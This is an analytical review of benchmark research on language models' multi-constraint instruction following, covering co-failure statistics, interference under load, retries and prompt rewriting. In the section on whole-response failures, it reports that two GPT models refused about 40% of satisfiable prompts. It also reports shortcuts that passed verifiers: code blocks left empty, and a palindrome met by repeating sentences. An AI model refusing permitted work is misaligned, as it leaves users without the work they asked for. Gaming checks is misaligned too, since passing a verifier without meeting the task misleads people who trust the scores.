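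The order of the groups also changed with training. One of the two trained models did best on format constraints and worst on sentence constraints, while the other did best on sentence constraints. The relative difficulty of constraint types therefore varies between language models. Model rankings may also shift between familiar and unfamiliar constraints. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B met all the constraints in 80.6% of IFEval prompts, compared with 71.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. On IFBench, Qwen led by 26.5% to 22.5%, though that gap is small enough to be chance.

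IFBench can provide even less evidence than IFEval about whether constraints fail together. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that only 44 IFBench prompts have two constraints. The benchmark's 58 constraint types can form 1,653 pairs.

### What near-ceiling scores leave out

A model can pass a benchmark prompt and fail a nearly identical one. Dong and colleagues measured this with IFEval++, a benchmark that has ten versions of each prompt: the original, three rewordings, three with an added constraint that the verifier ignores, and three with a changed parameter or task, such as "around 450 words" in place of "at least 400 words". Their metric, reliable@10, is the share of prompts for which a model passes all ten versions. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% on reliable@10. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and GPT-3.5 from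 61.6% to 27.9%.

Part of this drop occurs because a model has more chances to fail when it must pass all ten versions. If GPT-5 passed each version 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten 66% of the time. Its actual score is higher because its failures cluster on certain prompts. Dong and colleagues also ran the original prompts ten times each with random sampling, and Llama 3.3 passed all ten runs on 85.6% of them. Chance variation therefore seems to explain about 6 of the 21 points that Llama lost, and the changes to the prompts seem to explain most of the rest. Rewording alone lowered scores the least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings 90.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the versions with an added constraint.

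The same measure shows a difference between counting and format failures. Of Llama 3.3's responses to prompts with a letter-frequency constraint, 69.7% passed. If the failures were independent, all ten versions would pass for about 3% of the prompts, but they did for 45.5%. The failures were concentrated in the same prompts, perhaps because a low limit on a common letter is hard to meet however the prompt is worded. For JSON, 93.5% of responses passed. Independent failures would leave about 51% of prompts with all ten versions passing, and the actual figure was 58.8%, or 10 prompts out of 17. JSON failures look more like occasional slips that could happen on almost any prompt. Seventeen prompts are too few to be sure, but one would not expect this contrast if a single weakness produced both kinds of failure in the same way.

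Whether a model meets a length constraint also depends on the exact number. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word-count constraint and varied the target from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10, using "at least", "at most" and "around". When the limit changed from "at most 600" to "at most 610", Qwen3-8B could fail many prompts it had passed before. "Around" was the hardest of the three. A score on one target therefore doesn't reliably predict the score on the next, and IFEval includes only a few dozen targets.

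Some failures on the original benchmark came from prompts that no response could satisfy. Dong and colleagues found, for example, one that required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to avoid commas. They corrected these prompts before running their tests.

### Whether models that fail one type fail the others

Deccan AI's *IF Benchmark*, a 2026 comparison of GPT-5.2 High and Gemini 3.0 Pro, suggests that length, counting and exact-format instructions don't fail together. The company gave both models 278 prompts, and three people rated each response, with the majority deciding. This is a vendor's study and was not peer reviewed. GPT-5.2 fully satisfied the constraints more often (70.9% compared with 59.4%), but which model failed less often depended on the constraint type.

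| Constraint | GPT-5.2 High, failures | Gemini 3.0 Pro, failures |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences | 40% | 28% |
| Number of words (within 5%) | 18.8% | 27.4% |
| Keyword frequency | 16.9% | 24.7% |
| Forbidden words | 14.6% | 25% |
| Including a keyword | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Format, all kinds | 16.6% | 7.7% |
| Format, tables only | 42.6% | 10.6% |

If all counting relied on one skill, the same model should do better on both sentences and words. The reversal is weak evidence against that idea. Deccan AI doesn't say how many prompts had a sentence count, and the failure rates of 40% and 28% could be 10 and 7 failures out of 25. Each model would need about 120 such prompts, out of 278 in total, to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. The format result is stronger, with 63 violations against 30 across 379 checks. The study also gives two figures, 78.6% and 67.3%, for Gemini's success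 on prompts with competing requirements, which is a reason for caution about its other results.

Two models are too few to settle the question, because the correlation between any two types is then always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. The six models with published scores for all 25 types allow a better test. Dong and colleagues do not report how the types correlate, but their pass rates are enough to calculate it. The next table shows how closely the ranking of the six models on each type matches their ranking on four counting types: words, sentences, letter frequency and keyword frequency.

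| Constraint | Average rank correlation with the counting types |
|---|---|
| The four counting types, with one another | 0.84 |
| Forbidden words | 0.81 |
| Whole response in capitals | 0.56 |
| Fixed closing phrase | 0.43 |
| Valid JSON | −0.22 |

Models that are good at one kind of count tend to be good at the others. GPT-5 ranks first on all four kinds and Gemini 2.5 Pro second. But the models rank almost the same way on avoiding forbidden words, which requires no counting. A shared counting skill can't explain that, so the similar rankings across counts may reflect general ability, as they probably did in FollowBench.

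Mao and Chen found a similar result in seven models. The four numeric types have an average rank correlation of 0.86 with one another and 0.82 with choosing a value from a fixed set, which involves no counting. Much of this agreement comes from the gap between the three strongest models and the other four. The test conditions also varied. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran with thinking effort set to high, while Qwen and Gemma ran in compressed versions on a single graphics card.

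JSON is the exception. GPT-5 had the lowest pass rate of the six models on it, but the differences are small. 151 of GPT-5's 170 responses passed, compared with 162 for each of the two best models, and all the responses came from the same 17 prompts. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the observed −0.22 is compatible with a moderate positive link as well as with none.

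Other results suggest that performance on format can vary separately from performance on other constraints. GPT-5.2 broke more format rules than Gemini 3.0 Pro despite a higher overall score. In 2024, *Eureka* found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the older Claude 3 Opus in most IFEval categories but did worse on format, and that GPT-4o also did worse on format than an earlier GPT-4. None of these comparisons is strong by itself, but together they make it doubtful that a model's skill at counting predicts how well it keeps to an exact format.

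A factor analysis, which estimates how many separate abilities would account for a set of scores, could test this directly. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Mao and Chen reports one, and six or seven models are too few for it. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, which would be enough for a rough attempt, but they published scores by type for only six.

Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses from five models to prompts with up to five constraints. Most models succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones, though they report no figure for the agreement. Such differences in difficulty could also create a false link between two constraint types that often occur together in hard prompts, as may have happened on FollowBench.

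## Which constraints fail in the same response

IFEval, FollowBench and the later benchmarks combine too few pairs of constraints, in too few prompts, to show which ones fail together. Vasileva made co-failure one of the main questions of the Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), published in August 2026. It has 36 types of constraint, with 1 to 12 in each prompt. Programs scored 369,753 checks on responses from 15 models. This is the most direct evidence on co-failure so far, but it covers only part of the supposed family, because no CSE constraint requires a keyword to appear a set number of times.

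### What the prompts contain

Each prompt names a topic and lists its constraints. One sample prompt with four constraints asks for a short essay about renewable energy. The essay must avoid the letter "e", have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, use no word longer than eight characters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

A program draws a random set of constraints for each prompt, fills in the parameters, shuffles the order and discards any set that no response could satisfy. It discards about 32% of sets at a load of four and 98% at a load of twelve. The parameter ranges are the same at every load, so prompts with higher loads don't have stricter limits. Each model answered each prompt once, with random sampling turned off where possible.

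CSE covers length well, with constraints on the exact number of words, sentences, paragraphs, characters and lines. Its lexical constraints require or forbid certain words and letters, but the verifier for required words checks only that each one appears, not how often. The closest constraint to keyword frequency forbids using any word twice. For exact format, CSE has bullet lists, code blocks and tables in Markdown (a simple way of marking up plain text), but no fixed closing phrase. JSON appears only as the answer format for two reasoning tasks, so a failure there may be a wrong answer in valid JSON.

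### How Vasileva measured co-failure

Vasileva computed phi for each pair of constraints separately for each model and load, because pooling creates false correlations. Vasileva then combined the loads and took the median across the 15 models.

With 36 constraint types, a given pair has a 0.16% chance of appearing in a prompt with two constraints and a 0.95% chance in a prompt with four, so the analysis uses only prompts with at least four. It covers 601 of the 630 possible pairs. The other 29 appeared too rarely, in some cases because the two constraints contradict each other.

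The published totals imply that a typical pair shared roughly 100 prompts, which gives phi a standard error of about 0.1 in a single model. The median of 15 models is less noisy, but the models' errors are not fully independent because they all answered the same prompts. The average over hundreds of pairs is therefore much more reliable than the value for any one pair. The median also doesn't show links that exist in only a minority of models.

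### The pairs with the strongest links

Most links are weak. The mean phi is 0.067, and 322 pairs (54%) are within 0.05 of zero. The remaining pairs must average roughly 0.1 to 0.15 to produce that mean, so nearly half of all pairs have a small positive link. Only one pair is below −0.05. Vasileva at one point calls this the only negative pair, but the appendix lists another, the forbidden letter with the forbidden word.

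| Constraints | Phi |
|---|---|
| Markdown table and bullet list | 0.517 |
| Acrostic and number of sentences | 0.501 |
| Integers with a fixed sum, and number of distinct numbers | 0.490 |
| Numerical constraints with one another (average) | 0.275 |
| Format constraints with one another (average) | 0.241 |
| All pairs (average) | 0.067 |
| Lexical constraints with one another (average) | 0.047 |
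| Structural constraints with one another (average) | 0.039 |
| Forbidden letter and forbidden word | −0.039 |

("Structural" is Vasileva's name for the five length constraints plus one that requires the sentence lengths to form a palindrome.)

Vasileva attributes the strongest links between failures to constraints that depend on the same feature of the output. Suppose a prompt requires five sentences and also an acrostic on "DREAM". A response with six sentences fails both, because both verifiers depend on the number of sentences. One stray date in an essay can also violate both a requirement for the sum of its numbers and a requirement for how many distinct numbers it contains.

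To test this, Vasileva regrouped all 36 constraints by the feature their verifiers check, such as sentences, words, numbers or document format. The average absolute value of phi was 0.113 for pairs that share a feature and 0.058 for pairs that don't, a difference far too large to be due to chance. With the original categories (lexical, structural and so on), the averages were 0.087 within categories and 0.067 across them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

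The account fits the acrostic and the sentence count well, but Vasileva overstates it by claiming that a response with the wrong sentence count fails every constraint that involves sentences. Most of the fourteen constraints in the sentence group don't require a particular number of sentences. For example, sentences can begin in alphabetical order whether there are five or six of them. This may be why the average link within a feature group is only 0.113. At pass rates near 50%, the difference between 0.113 and 0.058 changes the joint pass rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

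The link between tables and bullet lists needs a looser explanation, because their verifiers don't share a number. One checks for columns and rows, and the other checks for lines that start with a dash. Both would fail if a model wrote plain prose, refused the task or ran out of space.

Scoring errors may also explain part of the link between the acrostic and the sentence count. Vasileva repaired the sentence-splitting routine, which had treated lists and tables as prose, but the repair went into six verifiers that did not include these two. If a prompt also required a bullet list, both verifiers could have miscounted the sentences in a correct response.

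Constraints that overlap can be much more strongly correlated. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), the correlation between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language is 0.866 in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.575 in Mixtral. These are among the strongest correlations in the study, which lists only those above 0.2. Both constraints concern clarity, so a muddled response is likely to fail both.

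### Whether length, format and lexical constraints form one family

Vasileva doesn't report the average phi between length and format constraints or between length and lexical constraints, which would be the decisive figures. The average for pairs from different groups doesn't settle the matter, because it covers more than 500 pairs, and only 24 of those combine a structural constraint with a format constraint. If those 24 averaged 0.3, they would raise the overall average by only about 0.01, so a substantial link between length and format could go unnoticed.

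The average phi within the structural group seems to be stronger evidence against a single family. If the numbers of words, sentences, paragraphs and lines don't fail together, there is no central group of constraints that JSON or keywords could fail with. But phi can't be large when one constraint nearly always fails. Three of the six structural constraints (exact words, exact characters and palindromic sentence lengths) pass 15% of the time or less, and 12 of the 15 pairs in the group include at least one of them.

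If the word count passes 15% of the time and the other constraints pass at their average rates, phi can reach at most 0.39 with the sentence count, 0.29 with a bullet list and 0.14 with a forbidden word, even when every response with the right word count also meets the other constraint. If a model never hits the exact character count, phi is undefined for any pair that includes it. The low observed values are therefore evidence against strong co-failure, but weaker evidence than they appear.

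CSE shows two small clusters of failures, one for numbers embedded in the text and one for document format, but no sign of a general cluster of length, format and lexical failures. Its results don't show whether keyword frequency belongs to either small cluster, and the averages don't rule out a moderate link between length and format.

### How weakly linked failures add up

Nearly independent failures still make joint success rare, because the individual pass rates multiply, and each constraint also becomes harder as the load grows. Averaged over the 15 models, Vasileva finds that the individual pass rate closely follows

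72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1),

where k is the load. This gives about 41% at a load of eight. The joint pass rate falls much faster, by nearly a third with each added constraint, and is 5.7% at that load. It first drops below half at a load of seven for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

The 5.7% is higher than the roughly 1.5% predicted by independence within each model. Even a small phi can raise the prediction noticeably, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. If every pair had a phi of 0.067, the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated outcomes, would predict about 2.7%. The remaining three percentage points may come from language models in which a whole response fails at once, which the median mostly leaves out. They may also come from the screening of contradictory sets, which could favor certain combinations of easy constraints.

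Vasileva makes a similar comparison at every load, but the large "synergy" reported at light loads is not evidence about co-failure. Synergy here means that models do better than independence predicts, by 26.4 percentage points at a load of one and about one point at a load of twelve. At a load of one, the prompt has no other constraint that could affect the result. The gap apparently arises because the prediction uses each constraint's pass rate averaged over all loads, which is well below its pass rate when it is the only constraint.

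A fairer test compares pass rates measured with the same number of instructions per prompt. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 15 of IFEval's instruction types, with 216 writing tasks and up to ten compatible instructions per prompt. They predicted the joint pass rate for six models, all now old, by multiplying the individual pass rates.

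| Individual pass rates measured | Average error, 5 instructions | Average error, 10 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| With one instruction per prompt | 21 points | 34 points |
| At the same load as the prediction | 4 points | 2 points |

The second row, which uses different prompts, models and verifiers, supports near-independence. A two-point error can still be large in relative terms when the joint pass rate is only a few percent. *SWE-IF* (2025) describes a similar decline in coding tasks, where most advanced models scored below 50 on joint success with three or more instructions. It attributes the decline to multiplying success rates across instructions, but a steep decline alone doesn't establish independence.

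Independence at a given load doesn't explain the first row, which shows that instructions models follow well alone become harder when combined with others. Phi can't detect this effect. If adding a bullet list made a sentence count harder in every response, the two could still fail independently whenever they occurred together. The phi values therefore don't support Vasileva's conclusion that constraints don't interfere with one another. *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, which measures interference directly, finds that about 12% of satisfiable pairs fail far more often than the rates for each instruction alone predict.

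A positive phi raises the rate at which two constraints both pass, so choosing pairs with a positive phi can soften the decline. Vasileva also concludes that no choice of constraints can do this, but that conclusion mistakenly assumes that pairs that are easier together would have a negative phi, which almost no pairs do. At their average pass rates of 50% and 54%, an acrostic and a sentence count would both pass 27% of the time if they were independent, and about 39% with a phi of 0.501. The practical benefit is small because the second constraint mostly repeats a demand of the first.

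### Which constraints decline most under load

The next table compares each constraint's pass rate when it is the only one in the prompt with its average over all loads.

| Constraint | Alone | All loads |
|---|---|---|
| Number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Acrostic | 99% | 50% |
| First letter of every sentence | 93% | 48% |
| Markdown table | 94% | 64% |
| Bullet list | 99% | 67% |
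| Code blocks | 91% | 67% |
| Scene description in JSON | 93% | 68% |
| Required words | 98% | 80% |
| No digits | 99% | 83% |
| Forbidden word | 98% | 90% |
| Forbidden letter | 47% | 51% |

Poor counting can't be the whole explanation for the failures on sentence and paragraph counts, because the models almost always get these right when the count is the only constraint. They meet an exact word count at most 15% of the time, however many constraints they are given. As constraints are added, pass rates for format constraints fall somewhat less than those for sentence and paragraph counts, and pass rates for simple lexical constraints fall least. Each added constraint lowers the pass rate by about 7% of its original value for structural constraints and about 4% for lexical ones.

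Vasileva attributes the difference to how much a model must keep track of while writing. Deciding to include "solar" takes one step, whereas a sentence count depends on everything up to the last full stop. Vasileva compares the pass rate with a partial score that credits near misses, so a response with 48 of the required 50 words scores 0.96 but still fails. She takes a large gap between the two to mean that a model understood the constraint but couldn't maintain it. Across the 36 constraints, larger gaps go with faster decline (a correlation of −0.584 with the slope).

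Some of the evidence doesn't fit this account. Vasileva cites "counting words" as a constraint with a large gap and a fast decline, but the label and the figures belong to the ban on using any word twice. Vasileva also lists the forbidden letter as a fast decliner, although its pass rate hardly changes with load. Vasileva later explains that exception by showing that in about 70% of genuine failures, the letter first appears in the opening fifth of the response, so models tend to use the letter almost immediately or not at all.

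The gap may also partly reflect how each verifier gives partial credit. A response that uses a forbidden letter once in several hundred letters scores nearly full marks, whereas a JSON answer is usually marked right or wrong as a whole.

Prohibitions are also easier to satisfy by accident. A refusal or an unfinished answer is likely to have the wrong number of sentences, but it usually won't contain the forbidden word or any digits. If such responses become more common at heavy loads, pass rates will fall for requirements but hold up for prohibitions, whether or not tracking is difficult.

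Even the passes for code blocks are doubtful, because in 82.4% of them the model wrote the opening and closing markers with nothing in between. Llama 3.1 405B took a similar shortcut on a prompt that required sentence lengths to form a palindrome. It wrote four sentences, repeated the first three in reverse order, and passed. On the same prompt, Claude 4.7 Opus drafted seven sentences, counted their words and revised them, but still missed two of the three matching pairs by one word. Claude's count was inexact even though the prompt had no other constraint, so the number of constraints can't explain the failure.

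### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva tested whether planning before writing reduces the decline, as it should if the cause is poor organization. The test covered Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and included a control condition with the same token budget but no instruction to plan. The individual pass rate declined at practically the same rate in both conditions, following 90.2% × 0.952^(k − 1) with planning and 93.0% × 0.948^(k − 1) without it. GPT-5.5 fell below 50% joint success at a load of seven with planning and eight without. Two of the models planned every time, and the third planned in 56% of its responses.

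The larger token allowance made more difference than the plan. In DeepSeek, each added constraint left 73% of the pass rate intact in the original setup, compared with 88% in the control. Joint success fell below half at five constraints instead of three. The smaller token allowance therefore probably caused much of DeepSeek's original decline, which was the steepest of all 15 models.

In the second trial, the same models were asked to check and revise their own responses. Joint success rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't change for Claude. Vasileva expected weaker models to gain the most, since they have more failures to repair. The comparison is approximate because a few second attempts didn't finish.

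The third trial gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. If a model succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^5.

For p = 33%, this is about 87%, a gain of 54 points. The predicted peak gains for the three models were between 51 and 54 points, but the actual ones were between 22 and 24. Nearly all five attempts had different wording, so the models weren't repeating the same text.

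The likely reason is that failures are concentrated in particular prompts. Suppose a model can never satisfy 45% of the prompts, such as an acrostic it can't combine with a strict word length, and satisfies the others 60% of the time. Its success rate on a single attempt is 33%, as before. Because retrying only helps with the second group, five attempts raise the rate only to about 54%, an increase close to the one Vasileva measured.

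This can be true even if the links between constraints are weak. Suppose the word count fails in every attempt at one prompt, while the bullet list always passes. At another prompt, the list may fail every time instead. Repeated attempts at the same prompt then have highly correlated outcomes, even though failing the word count doesn't help predict whether the list fails. Vasileva points out that independence between constraints and independence between attempts are separate questions.

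### When the whole response fails

Some responses, such as refusals, fail many constraints together for reasons that have little to do with any single one. Vasileva reports that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts on which they failed, which is close to 40% of all satisfiable prompts. Llama, Grok and Gemini Flash-Lite refused fewer than 1% of theirs. GPT-5.2 failed to avoid a forbidden letter 493 times, and 443 of those failures were refusals whose explanation happened to contain the letter.

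Cut-off answers can have equally large effects. Most models were limited to 4,096 output tokens, including any visible reasoning. When Claude 4.7 Opus had 16,384, it rose from tenth place to second. In three other models, 27% to 53% of responses lacked the answer tags.

Taking the median limits the influence of these models but doesn't remove it. Five of the 15 had either frequent refusals or frequent missing tags. Suppose all five had high phi values for some pair, and the true phi was zero in the other ten. The median of the 15 would then be the eighth-lowest of those ten values. With a standard error of 0.1 in each model, sampling error alone would put it at about 0.07 on average, which is as large as the study's mean phi of 0.067. This is an extreme case, because refusals don't link every pair, but it shows that the study's mean needn't reflect any shared difficulty in following constraints.

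Gemini 3.1 Pro's individual and joint pass rates are nearly equal, which makes its failures look more concentrated in the same responses than they are. The individual rate counts each constraint once, so a prompt with twelve constraints has twelve times the weight of a prompt with one, while the joint rate counts each prompt once. If the individual rate also gave each prompt equal weight, it would be above 50%, and the gap between the two rates would be at least ten points instead of under three. Gemini's failures are probably still more concentrated than those of most models.

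### How the results changed between versions

In an earlier version of the study, presented at ICML in 2026, Vasileva tested 30 constraints on 14 models and found less co-failure. The mean phi was 0.017, and 87% of pairs had a phi within 0.05 of zero, compared with 54% in the later version.

The difference may have more to do with the choice of constraints than with the models. The later version drops the valid-JSON constraint and adds seven new ones, five of which require the verifier to split the text into sentences. Adding constraints that depend on the same feature raises the mean phi even if no model behaves differently. The models, the answer tags and several verifiers also changed, so comparing the two versions doesn't reveal how much each change contributed. The order in which constraints decline changed too. In the earlier version, relational constraints (puzzles and other tasks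 about how items fit together) declined 2.4 times as fast as lexical ones, whereas in the later version structural constraints declined about twice as fast.

The ICML version also includes an experiment in which failures were far more strongly linked than in any of the text experiments. Ten models that can read images had to select items from generated scenes under up to eight constraints. Phi was 0.89, and a single factor, how accurately the model perceived the scene, accounted for 87.9% of the variation in joint failures. A model that misread the scene tended to get everything about it wrong.

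## How constraints and tasks interfere with one another

The near-independence in Vasileva's data doesn't rule out interference, because phi doesn't detect it. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Atul Anand and Sourav Chattaraj looked for interference by comparing combined instructions with each instruction alone, and their results look much less like independence.

### Stacking up to twenty instructions

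Anand and Chattaraj wrote 24 instructions and used the 22 that a program can check. These include valid JSON, at most 50 words, exactly five bullet points, all lowercase, an opening "Answer:" and a section headed "Assumptions". They added random sets of 1 to 20 instructions to requests for advice and collected about 300 responses per model for each set size. The table gives the average share of instructions the models followed.

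| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

GPT-5-mini did slightly better than the other models with five instructions but far worse with sixteen. The ranking also depends on the task. On programming problems with twenty instructions, GPT-5-mini and Sonnet nearly tied at about 44%, while Gemini scored 34%.

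Compliance fell least for lexical instructions and most for format and length instructions. The steepest declines were for instructions to write exactly five bullets, open with "Answer:", close with a "Summary:" line, or use JSON. This seems to support the idea that length and format instructions fail together, but part of the pattern comes from which instructions were chosen.

### How one choice breaks several instructions

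In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini returned 29 words of valid JSON. It met the word limit, mentioned a year and used "therefore", as required. It didn't add a "Summary:" line, include an "Assumptions" heading, keep the first line to ten words or write everything in lowercase. Choosing JSON made the first two of these impossible, because JSON can't have a bare summary line at the end or a heading on a line of its own. Anand and Chattaraj say it made all four impossible, but JSON can have a short first line and lowercase keys, and their own list of impossible pairs doesn't include JSON with either requirement.

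They then compared all 231 pairs with the prediction from the separate pass rates. These are some of the largest conflicts for Sonnet among pairs that a response could satisfy:

| Pair | Each alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| JSON; first line of at most ten words | 100%, 100% | 0% |
| Exactly five bullets; "Assumptions" section | 100%, 100% | 0% |
| Closing "Summary:" line; confidence line | 100%, 95% | 0% |
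| Three numbered citations; two named sources | 90%, 85% | 5% |
| JSON; three numbered citations | 100%, 90% | 10% |
| At most 50 words; "Reasoning" heading | 100%, 100% | 40% |

The published rates are all multiples of 5%, so each pair was probably tested with only about 20 responses, but the largest gaps are too big to be due to chance.

The pair that combines five bullets with an "Assumptions" section is relevant to the counting explanation. Sonnet always wrote exactly five bullets when nothing else was required. The section needs at least two items, so three bullets of advice and two of assumptions would satisfy both instructions. Sonnet probably wrote five bullets of advice and then listed its assumptions as extra bullets. If so, it had trouble deciding which bullets belonged to the total, not counting to five. Phi would be undefined for this pair if the bullet count always failed and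 the section always passed.

Instructions can also help each other. Sonnet followed both instructions significantly more often than predicted in 42 pairs, while 26 satisfiable pairs conflicted. Requests for named sources often benefited, which Anand and Chattaraj attribute to other instructions creating a section where the sources fit.

A single number per pair of instructions can't show which one interferes with the other. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a directed measure, in which one constraint enhances another if meeting it raises the other's expected score, and interferes if meeting it lowers that score. For pass/fail outcomes, though, this measure has the same sign in both directions. If P(B given A) is higher than P(B), then P(A and B) is higher than P(A)P(B), so P(A given B) must also be higher than P(A).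 Finding out which instruction interferes with the other requires testing prompts with and without each one.

### Impossible pairs and the figure of 12%

In 15 of the 231 pairs, no response can satisfy both instructions. Nine of these pairs involve JSON. Three combine all-lowercase text with a required line that contains capitals, two combine a code block around the whole response with a required opening or closing line outside it, and one combines "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words".

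That leaves 216 satisfiable pairs. Anand and Chattaraj report that about 12% of these conflict, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, which does not contain the estimate. The estimate matches the count of 26 conflicts in 216 pairs, and a simple binomial interval around it would run from about 8% to 16%. The published interval would fit 17 or 18 conflicts, so it may come from a different version of the significance test. The 12% applies only to Sonnet, and the same table implies 16% for Gemini and 11% for GPT-5-mini. Before the experiment, Anand and Chattaraj predicted that at least 15% of pairs would conflict, which holds for Sonnet only if the impossible pairs are counted as conflicts.

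They also argue that the pattern of conflicts is reproducible, because the rank correlation between models across all pairs is 0.23 to 0.28. Most of that correlation could come from the impossible pairs. If the same 15 pairs ranked lowest in two models and the other 216 were ranked in unrelated orders, the correlation would still be about 0.18, so the remaining agreement on satisfiable pairs is weak.

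GPT-5-mini had the fewest pairwise conflicts of the three models, but its compliance fell the most, so differences in pairwise conflict can't explain why. Anand and Chattaraj attribute its decline to the accumulation of instructions.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Differences in how constraint sets were sampled explain part of the disagreement with near-independence. Vasileva checked whether each constraint could be combined with others and discarded sets that no response could satisfy. Anand and Chattaraj kept such sets, arguing that nobody screens real prompts for feasibility. Their list of 15 constraint pairs lets us calculate how many random sets contain at least one contradiction.

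| Instructions in the set | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets with an impossible pair | 16% | 39% | 70% | 93% | over 99% | 100% |

With twenty instructions, even a perfect model that dropped as few as possible would follow only about 82% of them on average. To reach that figure, it would have to choose the right ones to drop, since dropping the JSON instruction loses only that one, while keeping it rules out about eight others. Some of the gap between models may therefore reflect which instructions they favored rather than how many they could handle.

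The contradictions also affect how the categories rank. JSON, "Answer:" and "Summary:" each belong to several impossible pairs, and all three declined steeply. About four in five sets of twenty contain both contradictory word limits, so at least one length instruction must fail however well the model counts.

Contradictions don't explain everything, because Sonnet's 60% and GPT-5-mini's 20% are well below 82%. Even without contradictions, instructions aren't independent. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, points out that requirements on the form of a response all apply to the same text, so each one narrows the choices left for the others. In one coding test that Kutomanov cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines to 79 characters in 97% of responses when this was the only rule, but in 2% when there were five other style rules. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 99% to 20%. These figures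 don't show whether the rates fell because of a limit of the model or because the combined task is harder.

Kutomanov avoids conflicts between instructions by giving models a meaningless text and rules that each replace one word with another, without restricting any other replacement. In 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, accuracy still declined as the number of rules grew, and the model could handle about 37 rules while getting 95% of replacements correct. So accuracy can fall as instructions are added even when they can't conflict, although results from an old model replacing words may not predict well how current models write essays.

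Uneven task difficulty can hide interference. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models and compared how often they met all constraints at once with the rate expected if success on each constraint were independent. Every model exceeded the expected rate, on average by 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. *ComplexIF* attributes this to failures concentrating in tasks where every constraint is hard.

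### Rewriting the prompt

If conflicts cause many of the failures, resolving them in advance should help. Anand and Chattaraj had Sonnet rewrite each set of instructions once before any model answered. The rewrite grouped instructions by type, merged overlapping ones, stated which should take priority in a conflict and ended with a request to check every item. Across sets of 8 to 20 instructions, the rewrite raised compliance by an average of 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini. Sonnet's compliance fell by 1.2 points, which was within the margin of error.

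For GPT-5-mini and Gemini, adding extra text or reordering the instructions had a much smaller effect than the rewrite. With twenty instructions, Sonnet did best on the original prompt (63%), followed by the rewrite (56%), the reordered list (50%) and the padded version (49%). Changes that leave the instructions intact can therefore lower a strong model's score by more than ten percentage points.

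Anand and Chattaraj also tried the rewrite on nine models from three companies and found that weaker models gained more. The rank correlation between original compliance and improvement was −0.85. The calculation exaggerates this link somewhat. Improvement is the new score minus the original, so a model with an unluckily low original score will seem to improve more. They ran each model only once.

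The gain is also ambiguous evidence about interference. A note on which instruction has priority can raise the average by leading the model to skip JSON when using it would violate eight other instructions. The model would then follow more instructions without becoming better at reconciling them.

### Adding a second task

A model can also fail a constraint because it has a second task to do. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, took 15 of IFEval's 25 constraint types, with six prompts for each, and appended a second task. The added task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarize. The models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, are no longer current. They passed between 86% and 89% of the original prompts. Adding the second task lowered the pass rate by an average of 6.3 percentage points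 for o4-mini, 10.8 for DeepSeek and 3.2 for Llama. More added work didn't always lower the pass rate further, as o4-mini passed 71% with three arithmetic problems and 82% with five.

The next table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, after adding one arithmetic problem.

| Constraint | o4-mini | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed closing phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Valid JSON | +6 | −17 | −50 |
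| Number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Whole response in capitals | −17 | −17 | −22 |
| No commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Number of words | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Forbidden words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

With six prompts per type, a single prompt changes the score by 17 points, so only the broad pattern is informative. But scores for word-count instructions barely changed while those for closing phrases and bullet counts fell, which is not what we would expect if the failures came from a shared weakness in counting. An extra answer also makes the response longer, which makes a minimum word count easier to meet.

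Mittal interprets the results as forgetting. A ban on commas applies at every token, whereas a model must act on a required ending after writing hundreds of tokens about something else. But the failures suggest another explanation. Mittal inspected 187 responses in which the model did the second task correctly but broke a constraint it had met before. In 169 of them, the model obeyed the constraint in one part of the response and not in the rest. One prompt asked for exactly three dog names as bullet points. o4-mini listed three, then solved an arithmetic problem in four lines that began with dashes, so the verifier counted seven bullets. Another response ended a rap with "Peace!", as required, and then summarized a news article.

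A person could reasonably take "exactly three names" to apply only to the names, so much of the measured drop may come from a disagreement about what the constraint covers. The dog names and the five bullets with an "Assumptions" section fail in the same way: a later part of the response adds items to a total that was already correct.

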